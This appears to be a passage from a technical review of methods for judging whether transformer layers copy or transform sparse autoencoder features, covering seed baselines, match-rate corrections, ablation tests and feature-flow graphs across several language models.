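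Makou and colleagues found that circuits also performed almost equally well on another sample from the same condition, with 99.0% to 101.7% of their accuracy on the original sample. Connections found in only one condition helped in the other conditions nearly as much as in their own, but had no effect by themselves. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model larger than 70M parameters.

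A stricter definition of what the circuits share would have hidden this. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. If a model has several routes for the same signal and each extraction keeps a different one, the connections shared by all the extractions may not include a complete route, even though each extraction contains one.

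In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. The asymmetry did not appear in a second task, subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

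To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, separate ablations had confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuits differed in both connections and function. Low overlap can therefore accompany a real difference in mechanism, but tests of function were needed to show that it did not in the Pythia models. They did not examine features inside the components, so we don't know whether SAE latents can replace one another as easily as these connections can.

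## Does low overlap show that a layer transformed its input?

A researcher who finds little overlap between the latents of two neighbouring layers may conclude that the layer between them transformed the representation instead of copying it. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two sets have comparable members, so anything in one set could also be in the other.
2. If the layer had copied its input, the same members would appear in both sets.
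3. The observed overlap is lower than copying predicts.
4. Therefore, the layer transformed the representation.

There is a reasonable case that low overlap shows a layer transformed its input. A residual stream copies features forward by default, so when a feature vanishes between two layers, the layer in between is the obvious candidate for the cause. Latents also change with depth as we would expect if the layers were computing something. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes early latents as mostly low-level, such as those that respond to words starting with certain letters, and later ones as more high-level. In the protein model ESM-2, the overlap between nearest neighbours was lowest in the layers that did most to bring related proteins together.

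But similar evidence has led to opposite conclusions. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* cites the SAE Match experiments to support the view that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged, while Balcells and colleagues found high feature turnover in GPT-2 small.

The first premise holds if the layers share a dictionary, but fails if a researcher compares latents by index number across separately trained dictionaries. Matching the latents only partly fixes this. The second premise can fail because a copied feature may appear in the next dictionary as a different latent or combination of latents, or because new latents can lower the Jaccard similarity even if none disappear. The third premise requires knowing how much overlap copying would produce, which few studies of persistence measure.

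Even within a single layer of a single model, different selection rules can give different sets of latents. Mei and Ma used two rules to select 20 latents from the same SAEs with the same prompts. The combinations of SAE and prompt change ranked almost identically by response strength under both rules, with a rank correlation of 0.986. But the selected sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.698, equivalent to sharing about 82% of their latents.

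### Low overlap as evidence

Low overlap is evidence of transformation only if it is more likely when a layer transforms its input than when it copies it. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{low overlap} \mid \text{transformation})}{P(\text{low overlap} \mid \text{copying})}$$

Multiplying the prior odds of transformation by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the overlap, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The denominator has to reflect how copying would look to the researcher, who usually observes it through two separately trained dictionaries.

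For sets of raw latent numbers from separately trained dictionaries, the ratio is about 1, because the overlap is close to chance whether the layer copied everything or nothing.

For matched latents, the same match rate can give very different ratios, depending on how many latents two SAEs trained on the same layer share. Suppose fewer than half of the latents have a match at the next layer. If two SAEs trained on the same layer share only 30% of their latents, copying would almost always give a result this low, so the ratio is again about 1. If they share 75%, copying would rarely give such a low result. Suppose the probability of this result is 5% under copying and 80% under transformation. The ratio is then 16, which would turn odds of 4 to 1 against transformation into odds of 4 to 1 in favour.

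High overlap is weak evidence that a layer did nothing. An MLP block might read two features and write a third, leaving both originals in the residual stream. The block has done real computation, but most latents from before it would still have a match afterward.

### The same-layer baseline

Researchers can estimate how much overlap they would see if a layer copied its input unchanged. They train two SAEs on the same layer with different random seeds, then compare them the same way they compare SAEs from different layers. Both SAEs learn from the same activations, so any mismatch must come from the dictionaries.

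The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B is a baseline of this kind. They also compared nine SAEs for an MLP in Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The trend as they added SAEs suggested that some latents would never have a counterpart. Many of the unmatched latents had good explanations, so we can't dismiss them all as noise.

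Agreement was much higher in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, in which Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. For each of the 16,384 latents in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average share was about 0.75, but most latents reappeared in either nearly every SAE or almost none.

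The table compares these results with one from *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for SAE research to prioritise consistency between training runs.

| Source | SAEs compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | Same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 7 residual stream | Nearest decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% |
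| *Position* | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Average similarity of matched latents | 0.82 |

The last figure can't be read as a match rate, because if every pair had a cosine of 0.82, all would pass a threshold of 0.7 and none would pass a threshold of 0.9. A baseline must therefore use the same measure as the comparison between layers. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average of each latent's highest cosine, the share of latents whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7, and a stricter share that counts only latents on which the encoder and decoder agree. It also uses absolute cosines, which would be a poor choice for comparing layers because a latent whose sign had reversed would count as a match.

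A baseline measured elsewhere is a poor substitute, because agreement between seeds also depends on the SAE:

- **Type.** In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of the latents in an ordinary ReLU SAE were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. The figure for a TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents was 52%. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%.
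- **Active latents.** Both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed less when more latents could be active at once.
- **Width.** Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between larger dictionaries. At layer 4 of GPT-2, however, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs, fell from 21.9% to 8.8% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%.
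- **Training time.** Longer training improved agreement in both studies, but about 8% of the GPT-2 latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The share of unstable latents also depends on depth. In GPT-2, it fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10. A match rate that rises with depth might therefore reflect more reproducible dictionaries instead of more copying. But Balcells and colleagues found that more GPT-2 latents appear and disappear in later layers, where dictionaries seem to agree more. If their SAEs also became more stable with depth, seed dependence can't explain the increase in turnover, which makes some real change in the later layers more plausible.

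The baseline for how similarly matched latents affect the output may also change with depth. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* found that, in the image model DINOv2, the share of matched latents with similar effects on the output rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Stable and unstable latents

A missing match is much easier to interpret if we separate the stable latents from the unstable ones. Suppose that transformation always removes the match, and that the next layer's SAE is as likely to learn a copied feature as another SAE for the same layer would be. A stable latent fails to reappear in at most 5% of SAEs, so the likelihood ratio of transformation to copying is at least 1/0.05, or 20, which is strong evidence of transformation. An unstable latent fails to reappear in at least 95% of SAEs, so the ratio is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is almost no evidence.

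Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to match a latent at the next layer of GPT-2. Unstable latents would usually lack a match even if the layer copied everything, so this difference doesn't show that the model copies stable latents more often. It suggests that much of the turnover in an ordinary comparison could come from unstable latents, whose absence at the next layer isn't evidence that the layer transformed its input.

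Unstable latents also look like something a layer might discard, because many of them respond to word fragments. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. Two SAEs trained on the same layer would therefore leave many word-fragment latents unmatched. A researcher who compared SAEs from adjacent layers would see the same pattern, and might conclude that the layer had replaced spelling with meaning even if it hadn't.

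Counting latents can also exaggerate the change. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did far less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing the stable ones.

Unstable latents probably fail to reappear because several sets of directions can describe the same part of the activation space. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of other SAEs almost as well as for its own. But the effective dimension of these subspaces was 59–65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, so two SAEs could share a subspace without agreeing on much detail.

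Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism more clearly with artificial data. They generated the data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of the features to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself much better than chance. If a layer copied such data exactly, most of the latents for those 20 features would still seem to have changed.

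### Correcting a match rate

A baseline makes it possible to estimate how much of the attainable overlap remains. If 60% of latents match between two layers and 75% match between two SAEs for the same layer, then

$$\frac{\text{cross-layer match rate}}{\text{same-layer match rate}} = \frac{0.60}{0.75} = 0.80$$

The uncorrected figure suggests that 40% of the latents changed, but the corrected one suggests 20%.

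This is only a rough correction. Dividing by the average baseline assumes that stable and unstable latents persist equally often. Suppose that half of the latents always reappear in a second SAE and the other half reappear 50% of the time, giving a baseline of 0.75. If the layer preserves 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, it preserves 60% overall. The observed match rate would be

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.525$$

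Dividing this by 0.75 gives 0.70, which is too high. If the layer instead preserved more of the less reproducible latents, the estimate would be too low.

Differences between dictionaries can also combine with a small rotation to push a pair of latents below the matching threshold. Suppose the layer turns a direction by 25° into dimensions unrelated to either latent. A pair that would otherwise match perfectly would have a cosine of 0.91, still above a threshold of 0.7. A pair whose cosine was only 0.75 because of the seeds would fall to about 0.68 and no longer match. The correction would count this small rotation as the loss of a feature.

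The two layers may also have different baselines, as in GPT-2. A baseline from the earlier layer only approximates the relevant rate, which is how often the later layer's SAE would learn a feature that the layer had copied. Training several SAEs for each layer would at least show how much the estimate depends on the choice of baseline.

### Other explanations for a missing match

Seed dependence is not the only alternative to transformation. Each alternative makes a prediction that researchers can test.

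| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The SAEs describe the same activations with different directions | Two SAEs for one layer also lack matches, and the unmatched latents span similar subspaces |
| A general latent splits into specific ones | Together, the specific latents fire where the general one did, and a wider SAE for the earlier layer already contains them |
| A specific latent absorbs a general one | The general latent fails only where the specific one fires, and a linear readout still finds the general feature there |
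| The SAEs differ in sparsity or width | Matching these settings restores much of the overlap |
| The layers encode the same features along different directions | Latents still fire on the same tokens even though their directions don't match |
| The later SAE failed to learn a copied feature | The earlier latent's activation predicts the later SAE's reconstruction error |

*Splitting and absorption.* *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* trained SAEs of different widths on the same vectors, so no layer came between them. The vectors came from an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent detected text that began with "a", including 96% of the cases beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent detected only 24% and 34% of these cases. Two narrower latents instead detected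 87% of the "ab" cases and 89% of the "ap" cases. If these dictionaries had come from successive layers, the general feature would have seemed to break up between layers.

The general latent's accuracy recovered in much larger dictionaries. The loss also disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that their sparsity limit was too tight. A researcher who sees a latent split between layers should therefore try allowing more active latents before attributing the split to the model.

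Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of disagreement between seeds. Absorption tends to increase with longer training, but so does agreement between seeds. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs. This is weak evidence because they trained those SAEs on MLP outputs, and the test for absorption was designed mostly for the residual stream.

The same embedding experiments show that width alone can change which directions an SAE finds. Of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% in one model and 69.4% in the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. The rest lacked a match in at least one, though the embeddings hadn't changed. SAEs of equal size also differed when trained on different collections of text, sharing between 26% and 59% of their directions.

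These results fit the paper's theory that an SAE of limited size learns the most common features in its data and leaves out the rarer ones. If this also applies across layers, a layer that adds many common features could cause the next SAE to leave out rarer ones that are still in the residual stream. A larger SAE at the later layer should then recover the missing latents.

*Different encodings.* Two layers can have the same features but low similarity between their raw activations if they encode those features differently. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, studied how superposition affects three standard similarity scores. Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment compare how similar the inputs are to one another in each network, and linear regression predicts one network's activations from the other's.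 All three scores depend on how each network encodes its features as well as on which features it has.

If two networks encode the same $n$ features along unrelated random directions in $m$ dimensions, the expected score for the first two measures is roughly

$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the score is only 0.09, even though the features are identical. Two networks that each have 1,000 features in 500 dimensions, but share only half of those features, would score about 0.17. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, pairs with fewer features in common sometimes scored higher than pairs with identical features.

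The formula greatly overstates the effect for neighbouring layers, because the residual connection carries most of the encoding forward and their directions are therefore far from independent. But when layers rotate features, low similarity between activations and low similarity between decoder directions may still have the same cause, so they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

Comparing SAE latents instead of raw activations recovered much of the lost similarity in the simulations. Liu and colleagues report a similar improvement for most comparisons between two image models, DINO and CLIP. But they trained those SAEs jointly, so each model's latents also had to reconstruct the other model's activations, and this objective alone could raise the similarity score.

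Whether a change of encoding counts as transformation depends on the claim being made. A layer that rotates a feature changes how it is encoded, but the model may still represent the same thing. GPT-2's first layer may be an example.

### Looking for lost features in the reconstruction error

A copied feature could survive in the part of the activation that the later SAE fails to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, using latents that appeared to vanish at the next layer. The test had four steps:

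1. Run 10 million tokens through the model and find those on which a vanished latent had fired.
2. At the next layer, subtract the SAE's reconstruction from the actual activation to get the error.
3. Measure how far this error points along the vanished latent's old decoder direction.
4. Compare that value with the latent's original activation.

If the later SAE had failed to learn a copied feature, stronger activations should have gone with larger errors along the feature's old direction. The researchers found no such relationship, so they suspect that the features split or merged.

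The result counts against one explanation, that the later SAE left the feature out, but it doesn't show that the feature was gone. The later activation $h$ is the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ plus the error $e$, so its component along the old direction $d$ has two parts:

$$d \cdot h = d \cdot \hat{h} + d \cdot e$$

The test examines only the second part, the error. In the toy case from the first section, two SAEs rebuilt the vector (2.2, 1.6), one with two latents and the other with a single latent in a different direction. If a layer copied this vector and the second SAE encoded the copy, the error would be almost zero. The vector would still have a component of 2.2 along the first latent's old direction, but all of it would be in the reconstruction, so the test would miss it. The test would also miss a feature that had rotated away from its old direction, even if the later SAE had failed to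 learn it.

Splitting is also an unlikely explanation for the latents in this test. Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as vanished only if its necessity was below 0.4 for every latent at the next layer, meaning it was active on less than 40% of the tokens where any given later latent fired. When a general latent splits cleanly, its successors fire only where it would have fired, so its necessity for each of them is close to 1 and the test would not have counted it as vanished. Merging is more plausible, because if a later latent combined three earlier ones that fired equally often and on different tokens, each would have a necessity of only 0.33.

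A more complete test would use linear regression to predict the vanished latent's activation from the full activation vector at the later layer. That vector includes both the reconstruction and the error, and the regression would find a feature even if its direction had changed. The same regression on the earlier layer would provide the baseline, because a linear readout may not reproduce the latent's activation exactly even there.

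## Causal tests of copying and transformation

Overlap scores, regressions and reconstruction errors describe activations recorded without intervening on the model. They can show that a feature is present before and after a layer, but not how it got there. If the attention block erases a feature and the MLP block writes it back, the two dictionaries match just as well as if the layer had copied it. If the dictionaries don't match, the layer may still have computed nothing. Researchers can distinguish these cases with an intervention, in which they change one part of the computation and measure what else changes.

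*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) defines erasure as a sequence of three steps. A component writes its output to the stream, later components read it, and an erasing component then reads it too and writes its negative. To follow an output $b$ through the stream $a$, the paper uses the projection ratio, the share of $b$ that $a$ still contains:

$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

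Suppose an attention head writes (2, 0), a later block cancels it, and a third block writes (2, 0) again. If nothing else lies along that direction, the ratio goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1.

A transformer can erase and rewrite information in this way. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that one MLP block can remove a vector of length 1 stored at a known place in the stream, and that a parallel layer can put a new value in its place. The proof doesn't show how often trained models overwrite features this way.

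### Taking one block away

The cleanest test of what a block did uses a single dictionary throughout. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste and colleagues apply it to MLP blocks:

1. Run the model on a text, and record the stream after the layer, $h$, and the output of the layer's MLP block, $m$.
2. Encode $h$ with the SAE for that layer.
3. Subtract $m$ from $h$, and encode the result with the same SAE.
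4. For each latent, subtract the second activation from the first.

$$\Delta z = f(h) - f(h - m)$$

If $\Delta z$ is zero for a latent, the MLP block didn't change its activation. Both encodings use the same latents, so any difference between them must come from the block, not from the numbering, the random seed or the matching threshold. Even a Jaccard similarity between the two active sets would be meaningful here.

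For example, suppose an SAE has two latents, one for the horizontal coordinate of the stream and one for the vertical. Each latent's activation equals its coordinate when that is above 0.5, and is 0 otherwise. Without the MLP output, the stream is (2.0, 0.3), so only latent 1 is active. The MLP adds (0, 1.2), which gives (2.0, 1.5) and activates latent 2. Latent 1 is unchanged. Latent 2 rises from 0 to 1.5, although the MLP contributed only 1.2, because the other 0.3 was already in the stream below the threshold. A latent that a block activates may therefore represent something that was already partly present in the stream.

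In a layer where attention acts first, encoding the stream at three points separates copying from erasing and rewriting:

| Before the layer | After attention | After the MLP block | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Active | Neither block switched the latent off |
| Active | Inactive | Active | Attention erased it and the MLP block rewrote it |
| Active | Active | Inactive | The MLP block erased it |
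| Inactive | Inactive | Active | The MLP block wrote it |
| Inactive | Active | Active | Attention wrote it |

The method has two weaknesses. The SAE was trained on the stream after the layer, so it may encode the other two points less accurately, especially if the layer changes the stream a lot. With a TopK SAE, like those Droste and colleagues trained, strengthening one latent can also zero out another whose value the block didn't change. Comparing the values before the TopK step would reveal this.

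Block subtraction also doesn't explain why the block wrote what it did. For that, a researcher has to change the block's input.

### Removing an earlier latent

Balcells and colleagues ablated latents in GPT-2 small to check whether their four similarity measures picked out latents that affect one another. They encoded the residual stream at one layer, set one latent to zero, decoded the rest and added back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that the stream differed from the original only by the missing latent's contribution. They then ran the next layer and recorded the average change in a latent there, ignoring its sign.

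Balcells and colleagues could remove only one latent at a time, so they had to sample. For each measure, they divided the scores into ten equal bands and drew ten latent pairs per band from each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers, or about 1,100 latent pairs per measure. The effect of removal rose with all four measures, but only weakly even for Pearson correlation, and most weakly for Jaccard similarity.

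Jaccard similarity might have done worse than necessity and sufficiency because it is symmetric. The loss of information about strength can't explain the difference, since all three measures use the same on-or-off activations. If four earlier latents fire equally often and never together, and any of them switches on a later one, each has a sufficiency of 1 but a Jaccard similarity of 0.25. Removing one could still switch the later latent off on a quarter of the tokens where it fires. The effects were measured in raw activation units, so differences in scale between latents probably weakened all four relationships.

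A large effect in this test shows that the later latent depends on the earlier one. The stream may carry the earlier latent's contribution forward, the blocks may read it and write something in response, or both. To separate the two, one could remove the earlier latent while holding the blocks' outputs at their original values. If the later latent's activation then falls from 3 to 1, the stream carried two thirds of it. If the activation falls to 0 when the blocks recompute their outputs, the blocks wrote the remaining third. Balcells and colleagues measured only the total effect.

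What later layers compute from a vector can be much larger than the copy carried forward. *Through the Looking Glass* tests this by adding a direction to the stream, at a tenth of the stream's usual length and at 10% of token positions, and measuring how closely the resulting change in later layers aligns with that direction. A direction added before layer 2 scored 0.11, and one added before layer 11 scored between 0.33 and 0.81. If the score is a cosine, as its description suggests, 0.11 means that the later layers' contribution to the change was about nine times as large as the added vector. The added vector was still one of the terms summed in the stream, so the model had both copied it and computed a great deal from it.

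### Feature-flow graphs

Ablating pairs of latents from the residual stream can't identify which block wrote a new latent. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev and colleagues trace each latent to its likely source by comparing decoder directions. For a latent in the stream after a layer, they find the most similar direction in three other dictionaries: those for the stream before the layer, the MLP output and the attention output. The three cosines put the latent into one of four categories:

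| Earlier stream | MLP or attention output | Category |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Translated: the stream probably carried it over |
| High | High | Processed: a block probably changed it |
| Low | High | Newborn: a block probably created it |
| Low | Low | Not explained by cosine |

Linking these matches from layer to layer produces a flow graph, which traces one latent's ancestry. One of the graphs that Laptev and colleagues built for Gemma 2 2B ends in a layer-24 latent for particle physics. Up to layer 6, its ancestors concern experiments and abstract particle physics. At layer 7, the MLP output contains a closely matching latent for datasets and measurements (cosine 0.82), while the best match in the earlier residual stream is a latent for dark matter (cosine 0.30). Laptev and colleagues classify the layer-7 latent as processed, but they set the boundary between high and low cosines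 separately for each layer, and a boundary of 0.4 would make the same latent newborn.

Laptev and colleagues checked the categories against activations in four collections of text: web pages, children's stories, mathematics and computer code. Whenever a latent was active, they recorded which of its three matched predecessors were also active. The most common result was that none were active, and they suggest that this is because some latents fire sporadically or the matching was wrong. The same latent could also fall into different groups on different tokens, so a single label per latent is only an approximation. From about layer 16, more latents had an active predecessor only in the earlier stream, and after layer 18 fewer had one only in the MLP output. This agrees with the rise in persistence that other studies found in Gemma's later layers.

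Latents with an active predecessor in the attention output were rare in Gemma but common in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs take as input a vector whose dimension differs from that of the residual stream, so Laptev and colleagues trained their own for Gemma, and they suspect that the training went badly.

To test for causation, they removed a predecessor's contribution at one token and checked whether the later latent switched off. They did this at layers 6, 12 and 18, on five tokens from each of 35 texts. Removing the predecessor with the highest cosine worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the top five, so the ranking carries causal information even among close candidates. When a latent had several active predecessors, removing one had less effect, and they usually had to remove every one to switch the latent off completely. Sometimes it stayed on even then,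 which implies that the matching had missed some of its causes.

These successes depend partly on the matching rule. It picks predecessors whose directions are nearly parallel to the target's, and subtracting a vector from the stream will almost always weaken a latent that reads along the same direction. Cases where a latent had active predecessors in both the earlier stream and a block's output are more informative. In these cases, removing the stream predecessor often switched off the block's predecessor, at about the same rate as the target. The block had therefore been responding to the earlier latent instead of writing independently.

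Laptev and colleagues also used the graphs for steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence its output. They started with ten latents for scientific concepts and prompted the model to write about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini scored the outputs for coherence and for how much they discussed scientific concepts. Weakening the related latents that the graphs had found in other layers suppressed the topic better than weakening the original ten alone, and the effect depended less on the strength of the intervention. Part of the gain may come from changing more latents. When they instead promoted topics such as religion or weddings, steering at several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text worse.

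Steering can't show whether a layer copied a latent from the layer before it, because two latents computed separately for the same topic would also steer the model in the same direction.

### A transition atlas

Flow graphs match a latent to one predecessor at a time, but a layer may produce a latent from a combination of predecessors. Droste and colleagues therefore built a "transition atlas", a catalogue of triples that each contain a latent in the stream before a layer, a latent in the MLP output and a target latent in the stream after the layer. Their main experiment covered layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, with three TopK SAEs of 33,024 latents each and 20 million tokens of text.

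They ranked the triples by how much more active the target $t$ is when the earlier latent $s$ and the MLP latent $u$ fire together than their separate effects would predict:

$$\frac{E[t \mid s,u] - E[t \mid s] - E[t \mid u] + E[t]}{\text{sd}(t)}$$

Suppose the target's average activation is 0.1 overall, 0.3 when $s$ fires, 0.4 when $u$ fires and 2.0 when both do. The numerator is then 1.4. If the separate effects added up, the average when both fire would be 0.6 and the numerator would be 0. A high score therefore suggests that the target acts like a logical AND of $s$ and $u$.

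Droste and colleagues found nearly 200 million candidate triples in the text, removed those with too little data and tested the remaining 262,735 by ablation. On tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active, they subtracted $u$'s contribution from the MLP output, encoded the changed stream again and compared the target's average activation with its original value. They called the effect strong if the average changed by at least two of the target's standard deviations. They then compared the target's direction with those of $s$ and $u$ to check whether a search by decoder cosine would have found the strong effects. A smaller run used Gemma-3-4B.

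| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

Decoder cosine would therefore have missed most of the strong effects in Pythia and about half of those in Gemma. In Gemma, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, so 53.6% is not an estimate for the whole atlas. This selection doesn't obviously explain why cosine did better in Gemma. The ranking score is close to zero when an MLP latent writes the target directly, whatever else is active, so choosing the highest scores should have removed direct writes. The models, layers and SAEs also differ.

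Other aspects of the experiment also make the 88.0% hard to interpret. The 38,125 effects are not independent, because many triples can share the same MLP latent and target and differ only in the earlier latent. The threshold for a strong effect is also lower than it sounds. The average latent in these dictionaries fires on 0.3% of tokens. If its activation were the same every time it fired, the standard deviation over all tokens would be about 5.5% of that activation, so a drop of 11% would count as strong.

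### Why cosine can be reliable and still miss most effects

Laptev and colleagues found that latents with a high cosine usually affect each other, while Droste and colleagues found that most strong effects are between latents without a high cosine. These findings are compatible, because high-cosine pairs can be a minority of the pairs with strong effects. The Pythia data support both. The table groups the triples by the cosine between the MLP latent and the target.

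| Cosine of MLP latent and target | Triples | Strong effects | Share with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% |
| Below 0.7 | 259,524 | 35,871 | 13.8% |

Strong effects were about five times as likely among triples with a high cosine, as we would expect if the MLP latent writes the target directly. But there were 80 times as many triples with a low cosine, so most of the strong effects came from those. A high cosine is good evidence of a direct write, while a low one is very little evidence either way.

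The geometry also explains how latents at wide angles can affect each other. In this test, only the SAE's encoder and its cut-off lie between the MLP output and the target latent. Suppose the target switches on above 1.0 and its encoder and decoder directions are the same. An earlier latent with a cosine of 0.4 and an activation of 2 contributes 0.8, and an MLP latent with a cosine of 0.2 and the same activation contributes 0.4. The total of 1.2 switches the target on. Removing the MLP latent lowers the total to 0.8 and switches the target off, though neither cosine is high. The effect depends on the target's encoder direction, which can differ from its decoder direction, so comparing the MLP latent's decoder with the target's encoder would have been a fairer geometric test.

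So a strong effect at a low cosine isn't always evidence of a new feature. In the example, most of what the target responds to was in the stream before the MLP block acted. A smaller experiment gives better evidence of computation. Droste and colleagues removed the earlier latent and measured the MLP latent, and 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs passed the same threshold of two standard deviations. The MLP block lies between these two latents, so it must have reacted to the earlier one, though the stream may also have carried the earlier latent forward unchanged.

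### False effects and hidden ones

An ablation can create effects that don't occur when the model runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with those altered by three common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions. For all three, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

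The problem arises even in two dimensions. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Removing a latent can also produce an unnatural activation. In GPT-2 small, the latent for Estonia almost never fires without the one for the Baltic region, so removing the Baltic latent while the Estonia latent is active creates a combination that the later layers hardly ever receive.

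Grant and colleagues point out that such departures are harmless if the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. Departures are harmful if they activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because the output may then change as the researcher predicted but for the wrong reason. Adding back the reconstruction error, as Balcells and colleagues did, prevents one kind of departure but not unnatural combinations of latents. Block subtraction avoids the problem in the model itself because no later layer receives the altered vector, though the SAE still has to encode it.

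Backup mechanisms cause the opposite error. If two earlier latents can each switch on a later one, removing either alone has no effect, and Balcells and colleagues warn that their test would miss both connections. Other components can also compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed during factual recall, another contributed more. It also found MLP blocks that partly undo the outputs of earlier components. If such a block normally cancels two thirds of a feature, removing the feature also removes the cancellation, so the stream changes by only a third of what the researcher took away. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation across ordinary training text, even after removing a single attention head, although the amount varied between heads. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a later latent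 was computed independently.

The result can depend on the dictionary as well as the model. Cho and colleagues, who also measured persistence by decoder cosine, ablated single-token latents in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* In Gemma-3-1B, they then checked how highly the token still ranked in the layer's residual stream. With Gemma Scope SAEs, the token kept a similar rank for 90.8% of the latents, presumably because other latents also represented it. With another set of SAEs for the same model, the figure was 68.4%, which would make these features seem less redundant.

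Measuring only the output can also make an early latent seem unimportant. In Gemma-2-2B, removing latents in the last quarter of the layers changed the model's score for the token 13 to 30 times as much as removing them in the first quarter. But removing latents in the first quarter disrupted the layers in between roughly 7 to 16 times as much as removing them in the last quarter.

These tests still have limited coverage. Droste and colleagues studied one pair of layers in each of two models, and Laptev and colleagues ran their deactivation tests at three layers of one model. Balcells and colleagues covered every pair of adjacent layers, but only in GPT-2 small and with about ten latent pairs per band. Match rates in these models vary widely with depth, so a causal result from one pair of layers may not hold for the next.
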